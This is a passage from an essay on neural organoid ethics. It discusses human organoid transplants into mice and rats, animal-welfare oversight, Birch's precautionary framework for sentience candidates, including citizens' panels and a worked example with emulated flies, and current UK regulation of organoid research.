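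A sleep-wake cycle would satisfy the brainstem rule, but a daily rhythm alone would not be enough, because many kinds of cell have molecular clocks that keep roughly 24-hour rhythms in a dish. Better evidence would be brainstem tissue whose firing switched connected cortical tissue between slow waves and wake-like activity. Researchers could cut or silence the connection to see whether the switching stopped. Giandomenico and colleagues did a similar test when they cut the fibres that drove the mouse muscle.

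Surgical patients could provide evidence about cortex that has no connection to a brainstem. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect a damaged hemisphere and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The disconnected hemisphere is far larger and more mature than any organoid, and it was once part of a working brain. If it showed lasting wake-like activity and complex responses to stimulation, the third premise of Birch's argument would be weaker, and cortical organoids would deserve more concern. If it stayed in sleep-like slow waves for years, it would be hard to believe that an organoid of a few million cells could sustain wake-like activity.

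For Croxford and Bayne, the relevant finding would be an organoid that uses its inputs. For example, an assembloid might keep a trace of a signal after the signal ends and use that trace to control a later response. The tissue itself would have to do this, not a trained decoder. Such a result would remove one of their objections by showing representation, but it would not show that the organoid feels anything.

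No recording could settle Owen's objection, because people who disagree about what a subject is would interpret the same recording differently. Wood and colleagues' prediction is easier to test. Their argument from natural development would be much weaker if organoids with several connected regions and a blood supply matured for years without progressing beyond sleep-like activity. Arlotta's five-year-old organoids cannot test this, because they model only the cortex.

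## Human organoids transplanted into animal brains

A human organoid transplanted into a mouse's brain gains a blood supply, senses, a body and a working brainstem, which an organoid in a dish lacks. But all of these belong to the mouse, which was a sentience candidate before the transplant. Researchers therefore have to ask how the graft changes what the mouse can feel, and whether the mouse would still show what it feels.

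### Grafts into intact brains

Human cells can change how a rodent behaves. Loike's *When Does a Smart Mouse Become Human?* describes mouse pups that received immature human glial cells and then outperformed normal mice almost fourfold in various cognitive tests. According to a summary from Stanford Law School, mice injected with cells from schizophrenia patients became afraid of strangers, slept fitfully and struggled to remember new things.

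The philosopher Andrea Lavazza (2026) observes in *When sentience becomes a moving target* that ethicists have mostly asked whether human cells might give animals new or better mental abilities. Erler (2024), for example, considers studies that might give the recipient animal full moral status. But the mice with patients' cells suggest that an animal can suffer more without becoming more intelligent.

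In 2022 Pașca's group transplanted whole organoids into the part of newborn rats' cortex that handles touch, before the pups' circuits were fully established (Revah, Gore and colleagues, *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, 2022). Quanta Magazine's *Lab-grown human cells form working circuits in rat brains* (2022) explains that this gave the human neurons a chance to receive long-range connections carrying sensory information. The neurons matured further than they do in a dish, and some responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also trained rats to lick for water when a light activated the human neurons. This showed that the animals could use a signal from the graft, but not what the signal felt like to them.

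Before starting, Pașca consulted experts at Stanford, who urged him to pay special attention to the rats' pain and well-being. One of them, the law professor Henry Greely, told The New York Times, "You don't know what you might see" (*Human Brain Cells Grow in Rats, and Feel What the Rats Feel*, 2022). Greely thought that existing oversight could handle the research at the time, but that the issues should be reassessed as the science developed (Stanford Law School's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells in rats*).

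### Making room for human tissue

Grafts in an intact brain have to compete with the host's neurons. Pașca says in NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that human brain cells develop at least 20 times more slowly than those of mice. By the time human fibres have grown a few millimetres, the mouse's neurons have made most of their connections.

In a study that *Nature* published on 16 September 2026, Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and colleagues used mice without most of the brain tissue that would compete with a transplant. Cottier explains in *Human brain organoid transplants mesh with mouse brains, forming active neural circuits* that they deleted a gene that controls the formation of the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mice lacked most of both structures and had about half the normal brain volume. The researchers call them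 "apallial", meaning without a pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex and hippocampus.

Soon after birth, the team placed four cortical organoids, each with about 100,000 neurons, in the empty space. Blood vessels grew into the grafts, which expanded to about four million neurons within a few months. In a group of seven of these xenocortical mice, human tissue made up 91.9% of the combined cortical volume after three months, according to EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice's Cortical Tissue*.

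That percentage makes the mice sound more human than they are. The researchers removed some 14 million mouse neurons and added about 4 million human ones, so roughly 7% of the neurons in the resulting brain were human. The grafts also lack the layers of a normal cortex, because the transplanted cells "don't know where up and down really is", as Pașca put it, and they lack several types of brain cell that the team deliberately left out.

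The grafts connected with the rest of the mouse's nervous system. Human nerve fibres reached as far as the spinal cord, mouse neurons formed connections with the human tissue, and brain scans showed coordinated activity across the grafts. The grafts also contained von Economo neurons, a cell type linked to social cognition that nobody had seen in organoids grown in a dish.

The grafts' contribution to the mouse's brain function is less clear. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich says that the study documents the grafts' anatomical integration well, but not their functional integration, and that their activity still resembles that of developing tissue. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research adds that nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid reproduces properties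 of the human brain or only resembles it superficially.

### What the mice did

The researchers compared xenocortical mice with apallial mice and with controls that had a normal cortex. Lavazza and NPR report these results:

| Test | Result for the xenocortical mice |
|---|---|
| Movement | Broadly normal, with some differences in coordination |
| Memory | Better than apallial mice |
| Behaviour with other mice | Better than apallial mice |
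| Spontaneous behaviour overall | Between apallial mice and controls |
| Withdrawal from heat and touch | Similar to both other groups |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | Less than both other groups |
| Standing on the hind legs | Less than controls |
| Walking after a period of low oxygen | Impaired, whereas ordinary mice are resilient |

Pașca is right to say only that the human cells are "perhaps contributing" to the recovery of lost abilities. The improvement might come from signals in the human neurons, but the grafts might also have helped the surviving mouse tissue in another way, such as by releasing substances that support neurons. Researchers could test this by silencing the graft in a mouse that had already learned a task. If the mouse's memory immediately got worse, signals in the human neurons were probably contributing to it.

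The heat and touch results are the least informative about suffering. Spinal reflexes could produce them, and Lavazza points out that they do not show that the experience of pain was unchanged.

A better test would be whether an injured mouse comes to prefer a place where it received a painkiller, as Crook's octopuses did. But the mice lack most of the hippocampus and might fail because they cannot remember the place, so a failure would be only weak evidence that they were not in pain.

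The behaviour in the dark chamber is more worrying, because researchers conventionally treat staying away from the centre as a possible sign of anxiety. Apallial mice also lack a mouse cortex but spent more time in the centre, so the missing cortex cannot explain the result by itself. Something about the graft or the operation must have made a difference, unless the result was due to chance. The report on standing compares the xenocortical mice only with controls, so either the missing cortex or poor coordination might explain the difference in standing. Researchers could test the anxiety interpretation by seeing whether an anti-anxiety drug made the mice spend more time in the centre.

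### How a graft might change suffering

Lavazza distinguishes three ways a transplant could harm an animal's welfare. The animal might suffer more. It might still suffer but lose the familiar ways of showing it. Or it might develop unfamiliar forms of experience whose effect on its welfare is hard to interpret. In each case, people who rely on the usual signs could underestimate the harm.

The purpose of the research makes greater suffering a serious possibility. Pașca told Dolan (2026), in *Scientists replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders*, that the main motivation was that human brain disorders are difficult to study when living human tissue is largely inaccessible. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) lists schizophrenia, epilepsy, profound autism and cerebral palsy among the conditions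 the mice could help explain. Some of these conditions involve a lot of distress in people. A mouse that reproduced them more faithfully would be a better model but might also share more of the distress.

Suffering that no longer shows in behaviour is harder to study. Researchers judge a mouse's welfare partly by how it moves, explores and behaves towards other mice, and the cortex contributes to all of these. Removing the cortex and adding immature human tissue could change this behaviour without changing how the animal feels. Normal-looking behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of welfare in these mice than in ordinary ones. Abnormal behaviour is also weaker evidence of distress, since a clumsy mouse may rear up less often without being anxious.

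The third possibility is the most speculative. As Lavazza acknowledges, nothing so far suggests that the mice acquired humanlike capacities. The presence of von Economo neurons does not suggest it either, because a cell type that takes part in social cognition in a human brain might not do so in disordered tissue with different connections.

Lavazza concludes that sentience in these animals may change during development, after the transplant and as the graft matures, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of the host's species. This is a practical concern because, as The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas* explains, human cortical neurons take years to mature fully, compared with a few weeks for those of mice, and transplanted neurons keep the timing of their own species. An adult xenocortical mouse therefore has a mature brainstem and an immature graft, and a welfare check two months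 after the transplant is weak evidence of the same animal's welfare at five months.

A mouse lives only two or three years, which limits how far the graft can develop. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, who did not take part in the study, told NPR that using the technique in larger, longer-lived animals would raise further considerations. Signs of distress would at least be easier to recognise in monkeys. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras* notes that genetically engineered macaques and marmosets already show behaviour that resembles anxiety and depression.

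### When to check and when to stop

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, served unpaid on the external ethics board that advised the project. She and Anil Seth later wrote a commentary that drew attention to the possible signs of anxiety. According to Lavazza, they propose checking the animals' welfare at intervals fixed in advance, and letting oversight committees require changes, or pause or stop a study, if the familiar signs of distress become less reliable.

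This proposal is demanding because it would let a committee intervene before it had evidence that any animal was suffering. I think that is right because otherwise the animals whose signs are hardest to read would get the least protection. But somebody has to notice when a sign becomes unreliable. Agreement between several independent measures, such as behaviour, stress hormones and response to painkillers, would be reassuring. If these measures began to diverge as the graft matured, the committee would have a reason to act.

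The researchers took precautions. They gave the mice extra food, weaned them later than usual, and used anaesthesia and pain relief. Pașca says the work had strong ethical oversight, and the team took bioethical advice before starting. They also ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old. Since the organoids were one to two months old at transplantation, the grafts spent about four or five months in the mice.

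Farahany explained to NPR that the team wanted to stop before the human cells could form a connection that researchers on human development regard as a hallmark of consciousness. She agrees with the choice but wonders whether an animal on its way to consciousness has interests of its own. Whether the limit makes sense depends on what sentience requires. Birch's five positions give different answers for the three kinds of mice:

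| What sentience requires | Could the control be sentient? | The apallial mouse? | The xenocortical mouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: mechanisms found only in primates | No | No | Only if the graft develops them |
| R2: mechanisms of the mammalian neocortex | Yes | Doubtful, since little cortex remains | Open |
| R3: the neocortex or a structure that does a similar job | Yes | Open | Open |
| R4 and R5: the midbrain, or in R5 also a structure that does a similar job | Yes | Yes | Yes |

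On the first three positions, a maturing graft might make an otherwise non-sentient animal sentient, and a time limit could prevent this. On the last two, the mice could have been suffering from the start, and a time limit would only stop the graft from adding to or changing what they already felt. Because the last two positions are realistic, all three kinds of mice are sentience candidates, and a time limit cannot replace welfare checks in the months before it takes effect.

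Age is also a rough guide to which neural connections have formed. If Farahany meant the connection from the thalamus to the cortex, which also matters in the debate about fetuses, the grafts in the 2022 rats already received input from the thalamus. Checking for the connection itself would be safer than relying on age.

Stopping a study usually means killing the animals. In 2018 Farahany asked whether researchers should treat mice with human brain tissue like typical laboratory mice, which they can kill when the experiment ends, or like research chimpanzees, which are allowed to retire (Hamilton (2018)). Retiring xenocortical mice would conflict with the time limit, because the human tissue would keep maturing for as long as the mice lived.

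Lavazza also wants ethical reviews to count the harm done before any transplant. The team culled most littermates that had an intact cortex, so that the weaker apallial pups would face less competition for resources. The culled pups may not have suffered, but producing each xenocortical mouse meant killing healthy animals. Assessments of the experiment's severity should also include the loss of the cortex, which is a serious impairment even though the mice walk well. Organoids are supposed to reduce the use of laboratory animals, but in this experiment they led to a new kind of laboratory animal.

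### The brainstem rule in a living host

The xenocortical mouse is the closest anyone has come to Birch's imagined organoid with a mouse's brainstem, although the human tissue and the brainstem joined inside the animal rather than in a dish. Researchers could test whether the brainstem regulates arousal in the graft, as the brainstem rule requires, by recording the human tissue while the mouse sleeps and wakes to see if the tissue's activity switches between slow waves and a wake-like state.

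Even a clear switch, which would make the graft and brainstem together a sentience candidate, would add little to the verdict because the mouse was already a candidate.

The reasoning behind the rule is more useful for the apallial mouse. The mouse lacks most of its cortex, but its brainstem works, so it remains a sentience candidate, as children with hydranencephaly do. Its missing cortex therefore does not show that it cannot suffer, or justify doing things to it that researchers would not do to an ordinary mouse. Lavazza likewise warns against assuming that losing much of the neocortex ends conscious pain.

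The rule does not cover what a candidate feels or how intensely, so it cannot detect any of Lavazza's three kinds of harm. It would classify a graft that doubled an animal's distress the same way as one that relieved it.

The rule also leaves open how many subjects there are. When surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between a person's cerebral hemispheres, both hemispheres remain connected to one brainstem, and philosophers disagree about whether the result is one conscious subject or two. A large graft that the mouse's brainstem kept awake, but that exchanged little information with the rest of its brain, would raise a similar question. If the graft had experiences of its own, the mouse's behaviour might show no sign of them. There is no evidence that the grafts in the present mice have such experiences, but the possibility is a reason to record from the human tissue as well as watch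 the animal, especially if later grafts are larger or more mature.

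## How to choose precautions while sentience is uncertain

Until the late 1980s, surgeons in Britain and America often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1980s report on an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. In that report, 77% of the newborns received either nitrous oxide with a muscle relaxant or only the relaxant, which stops a baby from moving but does not relieve pain.

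In 1985 Jill Lawson's premature son, Jeffrey, had heart surgery while paralysed and awake, and later died. The anaesthesiologist told Lawson that Jeffrey had been too ill for powerful anaesthetics, and that nobody had demonstrated that premature babies feel pain. Nobody had demonstrated that they don't either, and according to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, clinicians who withheld pain relief cited the risks of opiates, not evidence that newborns felt nothing.

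Doctors could not put off the decision until they had proof, because each baby still went into surgery either with an anaesthetic or without one. Kanwaljeet Anand, then a doctoral student at Oxford, tested what difference the anaesthetic made. In *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987), sixteen premature babies received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight of them also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl had much higher levels of stress hormones, and Yuki and colleagues report that they had more complications and needed more help with breathing afterwards.

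Anand acknowledged in print that none of this proved the babies felt pain. American paediatricians and anaesthesiologists still recommended anaesthesia for newborns in the same year. Lawson had also campaigned publicly for the change, and *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives personal stories like Jeffrey's as much importance as the research.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Jonathan Birch on the edge cases of sentience and why they matter*, Birch said that doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia worried about its risks and neglected the risks of withholding it. The example is less helpful for deciding how much precaution to take, because anaesthesia made the babies more likely to recover and so was worth giving whether or not they felt anything. Precautions for an emulated fly will rarely have such a benefit, so someone has to decide how much precaution the possibility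 of sentience justifies.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Ahteensuu (2022) compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The more demanding Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

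Philosophers call the first kind of principle weak and the second strong. Penn State's *The Precautionary and Risk Based Principles* explains that in the strongest versions, the cost of a precaution does not count at all. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises critics' objections that the weak kind is vacuous and the strong kind irrational. Almost everyone accepts the weak principle that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. A strong principle can forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, keeping schools open risked spreading the virus, but closing them risked serious harm to children.

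Research on emulations could easily produce the same deadlock. A strong precautionary principle would forbid a laboratory from running an emulated mouse that might suffer, but also from going back to living mice, which are more likely to suffer.

Birch requires little evidence to start a discussion about precautions, but leaves open which precautions, if any, to take. He derives his framework from the duty not to cause gratuitous suffering rather than from a general precautionary principle, so someone who rejects precautionary arguments about pesticides or the climate could still accept it.

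### When suffering is gratuitous

Birch proposes three principles:

1. People ought, at minimum, to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether intentionally or through recklessness or negligence.
2. If a being is a sentience candidate, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that create risks of suffering for it without considering which precautions are proportionate.
3. Informed, democratic and inclusive processes should decide what is proportionate, and should revisit the decision periodically and whenever significant new evidence appears.

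On Birch's definition, suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible on every reasonable ethical view, like torturing an animal for fun, or if the activity is defensible but the people doing it take less than proportionate precautions. For example, many ethical views allow some painful experiments on mice. A mouse's pain in such an experiment is gratuitous if the researchers left out an anaesthetic to save trouble, but not if they did enough to limit the pain.

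Earlier proposals often required people to reduce animal suffering as far as "reasonably possible". Birch thinks this requires more than most people accept, because people can nearly always stop the activity that causes the suffering. For example, they could avoid hitting animals by giving up driving.

The second principle applies even to people who doubt that a particular being can feel. A cook who believes that crabs feel nothing still has to find out why scientists think they might be sentient. A cook who never looks into it is negligent, and one who knows the evidence and ignores it is reckless. Even so, Birch says that if dust mites turned out to be sentience candidates, people might reasonably conclude that there is no proportionate way to help them.

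The principles require so little because Birch wants followers of nearly every religion and ethical theory to accept them. Adenitire, a legal scholar, warns in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026) that seeking consensus among such different views may lead to a minimal standard of protection. Birch's reply is that the principles say "at minimum", so individuals are free to do more, but this does not help an animal whose treatment depends on what the law requires. How much the framework protects anyone therefore depends on what counts as proportionate.

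### The PARC tests

Birch breaks proportionality down into four tests, with the initials PARC, that apply to the proposed precaution and not to the research. He thinks people should discuss these questions in that order, but he does not offer them as a definition of proportionality.

A precaution must first be permissible in principle, meaning that it could be acceptable in the right circumstances, given the society's shared values. This excludes measures that violate absolute human rights, such as freedom from torture or slavery. Measures that limit other rights can pass this test, because the law allows such limits for a good enough reason. People may also reject a legal measure that they find deeply unethical, and Birch suggests that some would reject compulsory vaccination for this reason.

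A precaution is adequate if it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. If no permissible precaution can do that, the one that reduces the risk most is adequate. Birch gives no number for an acceptable risk, and thinks setting one for all cases would be arbitrary. People accept some risk of injury whenever they drive, and how much risk they find acceptable depends on their values.

A reasonably necessary precaution imposes no harms or costs beyond what is needed for it to be adequate. In 2018 the European Union banned three pesticides that scientists had linked to the collapse of bee colonies. Banning all synthetic pesticides would have gone far beyond the threat the EU had identified. If two measures are both adequate, only the less costly one is reasonably necessary.

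A precaution must be consistent with how people treat similar risks, including any new risk that the precaution creates. People may depart from past practice if they have a reason, such as new evidence. If animal welfare rules protect one group of animals and neglect another, the reason should be a difference in the evidence, not prejudice.

### What citizens' panels would do

Birch wants scientific experts to decide whether a being is a sentience candidate, and members of the public to decide which precautions are proportionate. He fears a "tyranny of expert values", in which advisers build their own priorities into their advice without anyone noticing. When British scientists advised closing schools in March 2020, they were implicitly weighing harm to children against harm to people vulnerable to the virus. Their expertise in epidemics did not qualify them to make that choice for everyone,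 and Birch thinks professional ethicists have no special authority to make such choices either.

Under his proposal, a polling company would recruit a representative panel of at least 150 people. They would spend about six days hearing from experts together, discussing the four tests in groups of 10 to 25, and voting. They could invite extra members to speak for people, animals or AI systems that the decision would affect. The organisers would publish the options in advance so that outsiders could insist on adding others. The panel would then advise elected politicians, who would keep the power to make law.

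The experts would have to use ordinary words with fixed meanings to state how confident they were, which is difficult because the same phrase can be given different meanings. On a scale that British officials use, an outcome needs a probability of at least 40% to be a "realistic possibility". Birch thinks that threshold is too high. His definition of a sentience candidate uses the same phrase but covers much smaller chances, so a panel that applied the British scale would misunderstand it.

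Birch's confidence in panels comes partly from experience. When he gave expert evidence to members of the public discussing genome editing of farm animals, he feared "expertise laundering", in which experts' opinions are presented back to them as the will of the people. But he told 80,000 Hours that the public questioned the claim, accepted by many experts, that the technology would improve animal welfare.

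A university could run a smaller panel, and an ethics committee could use the same four tests. A scientist with no time for either could at least consider whether such a panel would accept the decision.

### Ten thousand emulated flies

Suppose a laboratory has a complete emulation of a fruit fly, which no laboratory has today. The emulation learns, protects injured body parts and weighs danger against reward as a living fly does, and experts class it as a sentience candidate. To study how memories of harm form, the researchers plan to run 10,000 copies for an hour each. They will repeatedly pair an odour with activity in the neurons that detect damage, then count how many copies avoid the odour.

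A panel is considering whether to do nothing, ban aversive training of emulated flies, or adopt a code of practice. The code would require researchers to justify the number of copies, use the weakest signal that works, end each run once the fly has learned, and let an outsider review the plan.

The number of copies is the easiest thing to change. If about half of the flies learn, a sample of 10,000 gives the proportion to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence, and a sample of 400 gives it to within about five. Researchers who don't need the extra precision can leave out 96% of the flies.

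| Test | Do nothing | Code of practice | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility in principle | Passes if the panel has considered the risk first | Passes | Passes, since it limits the freedom to do research but violates no absolute right |
| Adequacy | Passes only if the panel accepts the risk of the full experiment | Passes if the panel accepts the risk that remains | Passes, because no emulated fly goes through the training |
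| Reasonable necessity | Passes, because it costs nothing | Passes if each rule reduces the risk enough to justify the work | Fails if the code is adequate |
| Consistency | Doubtful if the laboratory reviews experiments on other sentience candidates | Passes if living flies get similar care | Fails if researchers may still do the same to living flies |

The code looks like the best option, but only if the panel accepts the risk that remains. If the panel accepts the risk of the full experiment, doing nothing is adequate and the code may be unnecessary. If it accepts no risk, only a ban is adequate, because nothing reduces the risk of an experiment more than not doing it. The choice therefore depends mostly on how much risk is acceptable, which the tests do not settle. Fischer, Gottlieb and Schnell (2025) similarly point out in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary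 framework* that nearly everyone agrees that people should not take excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering, but what this means in practice depends on what counts as excessive.

The laboratory may find it hardest to be consistent. Researchers have trained living fruit flies with electric shocks for decades, usually without the ethical review that an experiment on mice would need. A living fly is more likely to be sentient than its emulation, so a panel that adopted the code would have to explain why living flies did not deserve at least as much protection, and might end up recommending rules for them too.

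### Multiplying chances by numbers

Another way to choose a precaution is to estimate how much suffering each option would cause on average. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being that has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, given the evidence. They offer one in a thousand as an example of such a chance. They reason that people already take account of risks this small when they affect others, as when drivers slow down outside a school.

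Some consideration is not equal consideration. On an expected-value approach, the weight a being gets is proportional to its chance of being sentient. For a group of similar beings,

expected suffering = probability of sentience × number of beings × intensity × duration

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works. An intensity of 1 is the distress a mouse would feel in similar training if mice are sentient, so the totals are in hours of that distress.

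| Case | Probability | Number | Intensity | Hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated flies, low estimates | 4% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 4 |
| Emulated flies, high estimates | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| Emulated flies under the code, low estimates | 4% | 400 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Living mice | 90% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Whether the fly experiment is worse than the mouse experiment depends on which estimates one prefers, and nobody has good evidence for either set. The benefit of the code is much more certain, because using one twenty-fifth as many flies for half the time reduces their total by a factor of 50, whatever the probability and intensity.

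The formula can also show when a ban would backfire. Suppose that a living fly is 20% likely to be sentient, five times as likely as its emulation, and that both would suffer equally if sentient. If the laboratory responded to a ban by training more than 2,000 living flies for an hour each, the ban would increase expected suffering.

Birch would let a panel consider calculations like these but not decide by them alone. He argues that using well-being as a common measure for policy imposes a broadly utilitarian view on people who reasonably reject it. He also argues that nobody knows how to compare feelings across species, since scientists measure human well-being mainly by asking people. Both objections apply fully to the column for intensity. They matter much less when a calculation compares two versions of the same experiment, because the unknown numbers cancel out.

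### When huge populations swamp the sum

The same formula gives a total of 1,000 for a trillion very simple programs, if each has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and an intensity of 0.001 for one hour. That is ten times the highest estimate for the flies and more than 100 times the figure for the mice. A laboratory that followed the formula would neglect its mice to look after the programs, even though each program almost certainly feels nothing.

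Living animals raise the same problem. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of Birch's book and two others, puts the number of insects at about 10 billion billion. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together would have more than 1,000 times humanity's total capacity. Sebo calls the claim that a large enough population of ants could matter more than humans the "rebugnant conclusion". He uses "Pascal's bugging" for cases where beings, such as microbes, are so numerous that even a tiny chance of sentience dominates the calculation.

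Sebo accepts the rebugnant conclusion in principle but argues that it rarely tells people to neglect themselves in practice, because people know better how to help other people than how to help ants, and they have to look after themselves to help anyone. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that these reasons are only practical and could stop applying. They don't take a side on whether people should accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it.

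A simpler reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. A threshold of one in a thousand would exclude the trillion programs and keep the flies. But with any threshold, a tiny difference in probability could decide whether trillions of programs count at all. Many risks that are individually below the threshold can also add up to a large one.

Birch's definition of a sentience candidate avoids part of this problem, because it requires enough evidence to identify risks to a being's welfare. Nobody can say whether a given input would feel good, bad or like nothing to the trillion programs. The formula assumes that the training hurts them, but it would be just as reasonable to assume that it pleases them. If both are equally likely, the programs give no reason to prefer one experiment to another. This reply doesn't work for the flies, because biologists know which stimuli living flies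 avoid.

Attitudes to risk also matter, because the flies' chances of being sentient are not independent. If one copy can feel, they probably all can, so the laboratory faces a 4% chance that all 10,000 suffer and a 96% chance that none do. Someone who most wants to avoid a catastrophe will give the flies more weight than the formula does, while someone who most wants to avoid wasting effort will help the mice. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* describes a related choice about wild animals, where helping the most abundant ones could do the most good, but their probabilities of sentience are low and vague. In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), Żuradzki asks Birch to distinguish such forms of risk aversion more clearly, because they lead to different policies.

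### Whether precaution costs too much

Birch argues for erring on the side of caution partly because he thinks that wrongly denying a being is sentient tends to do it terrible harm, while wrongly assuming it is sentient often does less harm, which is easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that nobody can know which mistake tends to be worse without knowing which beings are sentient and how much they feel. They add that people can be cautious about different things. Someone who most wants to spare fish pain will restrict fishing on weak evidence, while someone who most wants to protect people's freedom will wait for stronger evidence.

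Żuradzki thinks that Birch should justify his priority separately for each area, and the examples support this. Giving newborns anaesthesia they didn't need would have had modest downsides, whereas mistakenly banning a realistic brain model could delay treatments for people who are certainly suffering. Birch's tests allow for this, since a panel has to consider a precaution's downsides as well as its benefits. The argument from freedom is also much stronger against a ban than against a rule requiring researchers to explain why they need 10,000 flies.

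Slow procedures can still delay research that would have passed every test. Holding a six-day panel for each new preparation would be unreasonable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that panels would have to cover many policies and many kinds of being, and meet again whenever important evidence appeared. A panel could reduce this burden by approving a general code and leaving ordinary ethics committees to apply it to particular experiments.

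Concern for emulations might also draw effort away from animals that people already know can suffer. On the low estimates, the ten mice matter more than all 10,000 flies, and a committee that reviews the flies has less time for the mice. This is a good reason to keep precautions simple for systems that are unlikely to be sentient. Some take almost no effort, and running fewer copies even saves computing time. The consistency test should also reveal when a committee is stricter about software than about mice.

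Another objection is that all these probabilities are invented. The 4% for an emulated fly comes from multiplying two guesses. Birch avoids the appearance of precision by asking whether sentience is a realistic possibility, but that judgement can be just as much of a guess. The best safeguard is to check whether a conclusion holds across a wide range of estimates. The case for using fewer flies does, but any ranking of the flies against the mice changes with the estimates.

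Critics also doubt that Birch can separate realistic possibilities from idle ones without taking sides. Lakhany, in *Walking the Tightrope* (2026), considers biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious. If Birch takes it seriously, every bacterium could be a candidate for sentience and the framework would give no useful guidance. If he excludes it because it lacks the right kind of scientific evidence, he makes the sort of theoretical commitment he wanted to avoid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly ask why he calls biopsychism speculative but finds midbrain theories credible.

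Birch answers in the book that supporters of biopsychism can go on believing it while admitting that it is too speculative to base policy on. That is reasonable, but it means the framework is not neutral, because it favours views supported by evidence of a kind most scientists recognise. It is hard to see how any usable policy could avoid this.

### Whether panels can do the job

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that ordinary people could learn enough about consciousness to judge these cases. Birch would leave that judgement to experts, who would explain what an emulated fly might feel and how much each option would reduce the risk. The panel of ordinary people would decide how much risk to accept. The critics also worry that whoever writes the list of options can exclude radical proposals, and this objection is harder to answer. Birch himself makes the same criticism of Climate Assembly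 UK, where experts gave the panel what he calls a menu of moderate options. Letting outsiders add to the list helps only those organised enough to do so.

They also expect panels to favour human interests. They calculate that if insects are 10% likely to have a millionth of human sentience, a panel with seats in proportion to each group's total expected sentience would have about 100 representatives for insects to every one for humans. Birch's panels would have no representatives for insects unless the human members invited some. He accepts this because he thinks people must choose to widen their moral concern themselves if they are to have confidence in the change. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), he writes that erring on the side of caution "requires many revisions to current practice", but a panel might well refuse to make them. He could answer that politicians, scientists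 and voters have the same bias, and that a panel at least has to hear the evidence before it decides.

In *Sentience and society*, the philosophers Wandrey and Halina question the division of labour, arguing that Birch does not take enough account of the values already present in science. Birch accepts that deciding whether a being meets his definition of a sentience candidate involves a value judgement, yet he assigns that decision to experts. If the experts decided that the emulated fly fell just short of being a candidate, no panel would meet and the public would not discuss the 10,000 copies.

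Birch responded to them in *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (2025), where he says his book is about what to do when a decision forces people to draw "a pragmatic line between the sentient and the non-sentient". The need for such a line does not explain why scientists alone should draw it. As a modest change, the experts could publish their reasons and any disagreements, and a panel could ask for a discussion of precautions even when most of the experts had voted against candidacy.

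## Rules and proposals for organoid research

None of Birch's citizens' panels has met to discuss neural organoids, and nobody has surveyed British opinion on them. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics in biology and medicine, no British law or regulator covers an organoid once a laboratory has made it. The existing rules apply to the cells it comes from and to any animal that receives it.

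### The rules that bind researchers now

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires researchers to have consent to store or use a person's cells. But the Act excludes material created outside the body, so it does not cover organoids or the reprogrammed stem cells from which most of them are grown. The law on embryo research stops applying once researchers have turned an embryo into a line of stem cells. A committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank reviews projects that use embryonic lines, but it has no legal powers and does not review work with reprogrammed cells.

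The legal position changes when researchers put an organoid into an animal. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid). Researchers need licences for the laboratory, the project and the person doing the work, and a local welfare and ethics body must review the project first. Because the Act protects the animal rather than the tissue, the same tissue can go from almost no legal oversight to full licensing on the day of the transplant.

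Official guidance on putting human material into animals still relies on a 2011 report by the Academy of Medical Sciences, which predates the first neural organoids. The Academy sorted experiments into three levels of concern. Experiments at the middle level require scrutiny by an expert body. They include those that might make an animal's brain work in a more "human-like" way, a term the Academy didn't define.

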